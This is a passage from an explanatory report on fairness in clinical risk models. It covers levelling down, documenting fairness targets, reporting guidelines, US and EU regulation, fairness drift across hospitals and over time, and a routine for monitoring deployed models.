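| TPR | 87.5% | 62.5% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| FPR | 40.6% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Cases missed | 25 | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| Score given to patients with a 20% risk | 20% | 15.5% | 20% | 27.1% |
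| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 110 | 100 | 44 | 44 |

The TPR gap fell from 24 percentage points to 1 and the FPR gap from 26 to 1, but nobody in group B benefited. In group A, the clinic misses 50 more cases and spares 200 patients a false positive. If one missed case counts as much as five false positives, the net harm is equivalent to ten missed cases. Reporting only the gaps would make this result look like a success.

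To detect levelling down, a team has to report each group's results before and after the change, on the same patients. The TPR alone would exaggerate the harm here because it leaves out the 200 false positives. The team also needs to report calibration, which shows whether the threshold still corresponds to the risk the clinic assumes, and net benefit, which combines the two kinds of error. For small groups, the team should also give a confidence interval for the change, as Pfohl and colleagues did in 2022 by comparing both models on the same bootstrap samples.

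A team can also forbid levelling down in advance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that a gap can't be closed at the better-off group's expense. The team could then equalize the TPRs for groups A and B only by raising group B's to match group A's. With the present scores, this would add about 19 false positives for each extra case found, and the clinic's limit is five. The clinic would do better to keep the gap for now and look for a test or a piece of patient history that could pick out the 40 future cases among group B's 800 low-scoring patients.

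## Documenting the choice and checking it after deployment

A team should write down its choice of fairness target, with the reasons, before the model goes live. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats choosing a fairness metric as a policy decision, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening. Patients and staff can challenge that decision only if they can see what it is and who made it.

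The table shows a possible record for the invented model with groups A and B, supposing that flagged patients get a scan.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Clinicians offer a scan at a risk of 20% or more, with no limit on scans |
| Harms | Missing a case is as bad as four needless scans |
| Groups | A and B, as patients describe themselves, plus patients whose group is unknown |
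| Outcome and its known faults | A diagnosis within a year, though patients who never had a scan count as healthy |
| Target | One threshold for everyone and calibrated scores in both groups, with equalized odds as a check |
| Rejected alternatives | Demographic parity and exact equalized odds, because either would withhold scans from patients with a 20% risk or give them to patients with a 5% risk |
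| Tolerated gap | Each group's TPR may be up to 10 percentage points below the rate that the scores predict |
| Uncertainty | About 9 points either way in group B, which has 110 cases a year |
| People consulted | Clinicians, patients from both groups and the hospital's lawyers |

The tolerated gap is useful only if the measured gap is reported with its uncertainty. The 14-point shortfall in group B's TPR in the earlier example would have a 95% interval from about 5 to 23 points. The shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be within the 10-point tolerance. The team should then collect more data instead of recording a pass or a failure.

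Some researchers already set numerical limits. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days of entering intensive care. The researchers flagged any group whose AUC was more than 0.03 below the overall figure, or whose predicted and observed death rates differed by more than 2 percentage points. They flagged five groups, including one of 895 Black patients whose predicted and observed rates differed by 2.4 points. If 10% of a group that size died, chance alone could shift the observed rate by about 2 points either way, so a much stricter limit would mostly produce false alarms.

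The team should set its limits before it sees the results. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* postponed its subgroup tests to a later study so that the groups, sample size and fairness criterion could be fixed in advance. That is a sensible reason to wait, as long as no hospital uses the model in the meantime.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Three guidelines deal with fairness in clinical models, and none prescribes a metric. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, researchers who publish a prediction model should describe known health inequalities, explain what they did about fairness and why, and report performance in key groups with confidence intervals. They should also report whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across groups.

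PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps reviewers judge a model's quality and risk of bias. Reviewers can use its questions about the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis to look for faults that affect one group more than another. STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations on health datasets. Under these, those who compile a dataset should report which groups are missing from it and any known biases, and developers should test their models in groups at risk of harm.

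A paper could comply with all three guidelines whether its model was designed for demographic parity or equalized odds. The guidelines are most useful for the entries on groups and outcomes in the team's record, and give little help with the size of the tolerated gap.

### US rules on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule, available on govinfo, extends this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as software. Since May 2025, section 92.210 of the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

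A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among those parts, and the Department of Health and Human Services confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force.

Section 92.210 does not ban race as an input, but a hospital that uses a model with race in it should be able to justify this, for example with evidence that leaving race out would underestimate risk in one group. The section does not mention thresholds, but the general ban on discrimination still applies. If a clinic sets a different threshold for each racial group, it treats patients with the same risk differently because of their race. That is harder to defend than a shared threshold, even when the aim is equalized odds, so a team should get legal advice before doing this.

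Hospitals will soon have less help finding out what their predictive tools contain. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these facts, including who built the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, also lists the use of demographic data.

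In October 2026, the federal office for health information technology (ONC) issued a rule, HTI-5, that ends this requirement. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as much narrower than the proposal, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it still eliminates these "model cards" for AI. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026 and the rest on January 1, 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

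HTI-5 ends vendors' duty to disclose a tool's inputs, though it does not regulate thresholds or the use of race. Hospitals still have a duty under Section 1557 to look for race among those inputs, so their contracts should require vendors to disclose them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Developers of such software must check their training and test data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. They must also monitor the system after sale and, where appropriate, explain in the instructions how well it works for particular groups.

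These duties were originally set to apply from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest, so developers should confirm which date applies to their device.

The Act sets no fairness metric and has no specific rule on group thresholds. It lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias, which helps a team calculate the measures by ethnic group. This permission does not settle whether the finished model may use ethnicity to score a patient, because that also depends on data protection and discrimination law.

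### Why a model can stop meeting its target

A model can meet its target at launch and miss it a year later, even if nobody has changed the model. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out what must stay constant for each gap to stay the same. If X stands for a patient's predictors, the conditions are:

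- **Demographic parity:** P(X | A) must not change, so each group must keep the same mix of predictors.
- **Equalized odds:** P(X | Y, A) must not change, so each group must keep the same mix of predictors among patients with the outcome, and also among patients without it.

Suppose the base rate in group B rises from 11% to 20%. The disease may have become more common but look the same in those who have it. Alternatively, more high-risk patients may have started coming to the clinic, so that group B now has the same mix of scores as group A. The table uses the 20% threshold, and nothing changes in group A.

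| Measure | At launch | Disease more common in group B | More high-risk patients in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in group B | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| Gap in selection rates | 30 points | 26 points | 0 |
| Gap in TPR | 24 points | 24 points | 0 |
| Gap in FPR | 26 points | 26 points | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon disparity, whole groups | 0.073 bits | 0.052 bits | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon disparity, with the outcome | 0.058 bits | 0.058 bits | 0 |
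| Jensen-Shannon disparity, without the outcome | 0.063 bits | 0.063 bits | 0 |
| True risk of group B patients who score 20% | 20% | 34% | 20% |

When only the base rate changes, as in the middle column, demographic parity and whole-group Jensen-Shannon disparity change, but equalized odds and the disparity within each outcome do not. An auditor would see demographic parity improve and equalized odds stay the same, even though the model now underestimates risk throughout group B. Patients in that group with a predicted risk of 5% have a true risk of nearly 10%, so a clinic with a threshold of 7.5% would wrongly leave all of them unflagged.

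The team has to compare scores with outcomes to find the problem, because the distribution of scores barely shifts. The Jensen-Shannon disparity between group B's scores before and after the change is only about 0.003 bits, although the base rate has nearly doubled.

In the last column, every gap disappears because different patients have arrived, and the gaps would return if those patients left. Changing the threshold or the number of places can have equally abrupt effects, as it did for groups A and C when the programme shrank.

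Clinicians can also change the results by acting on the score. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 patients would die without extra care, and the model flags 80 of them. Treatment saves 40 of the flagged patients in one group and 10 in the other. The hospital then records 60 deaths in the first group, 40 of them flagged, and 90 in the second, 70 of them flagged. The recorded TPRs are 67% and 78%, so the model seems to work worse in the group that benefited more. A model retrained on these records would learn that the patients saved by treatment were at low risk.

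### Tests in new hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues found large changes in fairness when they moved models to new settings. They trained a model to recognize skin conditions in photographs, using 12,024 cases from 17 US clinics, and counted it as accurate when the correct condition was among its top three predictions. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1 percentage point in US test cases, but by up to 13 points in 1,843 cases from Colombia.

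The Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of conditions, and in at least one group sent more photographs per case. Demographics, outcomes and predictors had therefore all changed at once, and neither condition for stable fairness gaps held. A correction designed for only one kind of change would probably have failed.

A model's fairness can change even between wards of the same hospital. Schrouff and colleagues also trained a model on general intensive care patients in Boston to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it on cardiac patients in the same hospital. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 points. Patients aged 45 to 64 went from being one of the groups the model performed worst on to one of those it performed better on.

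In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment to test whether developers can choose a model that will stay fair elsewhere. They trained 3,456 versions of a chest X-ray model on one Boston dataset and tested them on others. Versions that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere too. Fairness, which they measured as equal rates of missed disease, was much less consistent. In 5 of the 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, versions that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In 3 more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere.

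In a separate test, a model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at nearly the same rate. In Boston, its error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A hospital that relied on Stanford's results would have missed the larger increase for women.

Yang and colleagues found that models that encoded less information about patients' demographics were often fairer in new settings. This could help a developer who cannot test at every hospital choose a model. It doesn't replace local testing, because the pattern is a tendency across many models and may not hold at the next hospital.

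### Ten years of surgical predictions

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied fairness drift, or how fairness changes over time. They trained models on data from 2013 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, with and without updates, on nearly 1.6 million more operations.

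The updates followed common practice. Software monitored calibration across all patients and adjusted the model when calibration worsened. This happened twice for deaths, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmissions. Nobody used fairness to decide when or how to update.

In the original models, the gaps in accuracy and false positive rate between women and men grew for all three outcomes. Updating the models brought these gaps back to about their initial size for readmission, slowed their growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating it improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the resulting gap.

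Calibration gaps followed a different pattern. In the pneumonia model, the gap between the sexes narrowed over time because calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women. Updating the model restored calibration mainly for men, and the gap widened again. A team that tracked only the gap would have been misled about whether the model was getting better or worse.

Davis and colleagues looked for changes in the gaps and did not try to explain each one. Some gaps were to be expected from the start, because women had fewer complications than men. The readmission rate also fell, from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. The results are good evidence that gaps change over time and that an update can widen or narrow them, but weaker evidence that the models became unfair.

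### CHARTwatch in use

Most fairness studies examine only the model's predictions, but an evaluation of CHARTwatch also examined the care that patients received. CHARTwatch monitors patients on the general medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto and alerts staff when a patient is at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that unexpected deaths fell by 26% after the hospital introduced it.

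Researchers compared groups by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood, before and after CHARTwatch launched in late 2020. The true positive rate was similar across groups. The false positive rate was higher in the oldest patients but did not differ meaningfully among the other groups, so CHARTwatch came close to equal opportunity but did not meet equalized odds by age. Older patients are more likely to die in hospital, which could explain their higher false positive rate.

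Excluding patients in palliative care, mortality fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall. The researchers found no statistically significant change within any group, which probably reflects the small number of deaths more than a lack of benefit.

The clearest change was in code status orders, which record whether staff should try to resuscitate a patient. Among homeless patients at high risk, the share with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. Staff may have started having conversations they had previously neglected. But an order can also limit treatment, so the hospital would need to know what these patients chose and how freely they chose it before counting the increase as a gain in fairness.

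The study has gaps that a monitoring plan should try to avoid. The hospital had no reliable data on race or language, so the researchers used neighbourhood as a substitute. They also had no record of how clinicians responded to alerts, so if outcomes had differed between groups, they could not have told whether the model or the staff caused the difference.

Results from one early warning model don't carry over to another. Byrd (2023) tested a commercial deterioration index and found that measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. The result for undisclosed ethnicity is a reason to analyse patients whose group is unknown as a separate category instead of dropping them.

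### A monitoring routine

Some checks need only scores and can start at once, while others have to wait for outcomes.

| What to recompute for each group | How often |
|---|---|
| Selection rate, distribution of scores, and share of patients without a usable score | Monthly |
| Share of flagged patients who receive the test, treatment or place, and share whom clinicians overrule | Quarterly |
| Base rate, calibration near the threshold, TPR, FPR and net benefit, with intervals | Whenever enough new outcomes have accumulated, and at least once a year |
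| True outcomes in a random sample of unflagged patients | Yearly, if the test is safe enough |
| All of these | Before and after any change to the model, the threshold or the number of places |

In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, a researcher named Parikh argued that hospitals should track how an algorithm changes decisions and which patients those changes affect, because statistics such as the AUC don't necessarily reflect the effect on patients. The quarterly check tracks these changes. Jensen-Shannon disparity is better suited to the monthly check, where it can compare a group's current scores with its scores at launch. Small samples can differ by chance, so the team should judge the disparity with a permutation test and should not use the four-fifths rule as an alarm for selection rates.

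The number of patients with the outcome determines how precisely a team can measure a gap in TPR. The next table assumes a TPR of about 80% in two groups of equal size.

| Margin of error for the TPR gap | Cases needed per group | Patients needed per group if 11% have the outcome | Patients needed per group if 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points either way | About 120 | About 1,100 | About 12,300 |
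| 5 points either way | About 490 | About 4,500 | About 49,200 |

Even the veterans' hospitals, with about 3,700 operations on women each quarter, would record fewer than 40 deaths among those women. A TPR of 80% for women would therefore have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. For rare outcomes, a team should combine several quarters of results and update the total as new results arrive. A single hospital may have to share results with others that use the same model.

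After an unfavourable result, the team may need to repair the model or reconsider the fairness target. If a group's scores no longer match its outcomes, the team should check whether doctors have changed how they test for or record the condition before recalibrating. It should accept an update only if no group loses net benefit, or if it can justify the loss in writing.

The team should reopen the choice of target itself if one of the reasons in its record no longer holds:

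- Places have become limited, or a limit has gone.
- A new treatment or guideline has changed the balance of harm and benefit, and so the threshold.
- Tests of unflagged patients show that doctors miss the outcome more often in one group.
- Clinicians respond differently to the same score in different groups.
- The whole confidence interval for a gap lies outside the tolerance, and neither recalibration nor a difference in risk explains it.
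- A change in the law affects the use of a group characteristic or a group threshold.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* leaves researchers and policymakers to decide when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to suspend a tool. A reasonable rule is to suspend it for any group that would now do better under the care the tool replaced. For UTICalc, that would mean going back to doctors' own judgement about which feverish children in that group need a catheter. The team should write this rule into the record before launch and name the person who can switch the tool off.
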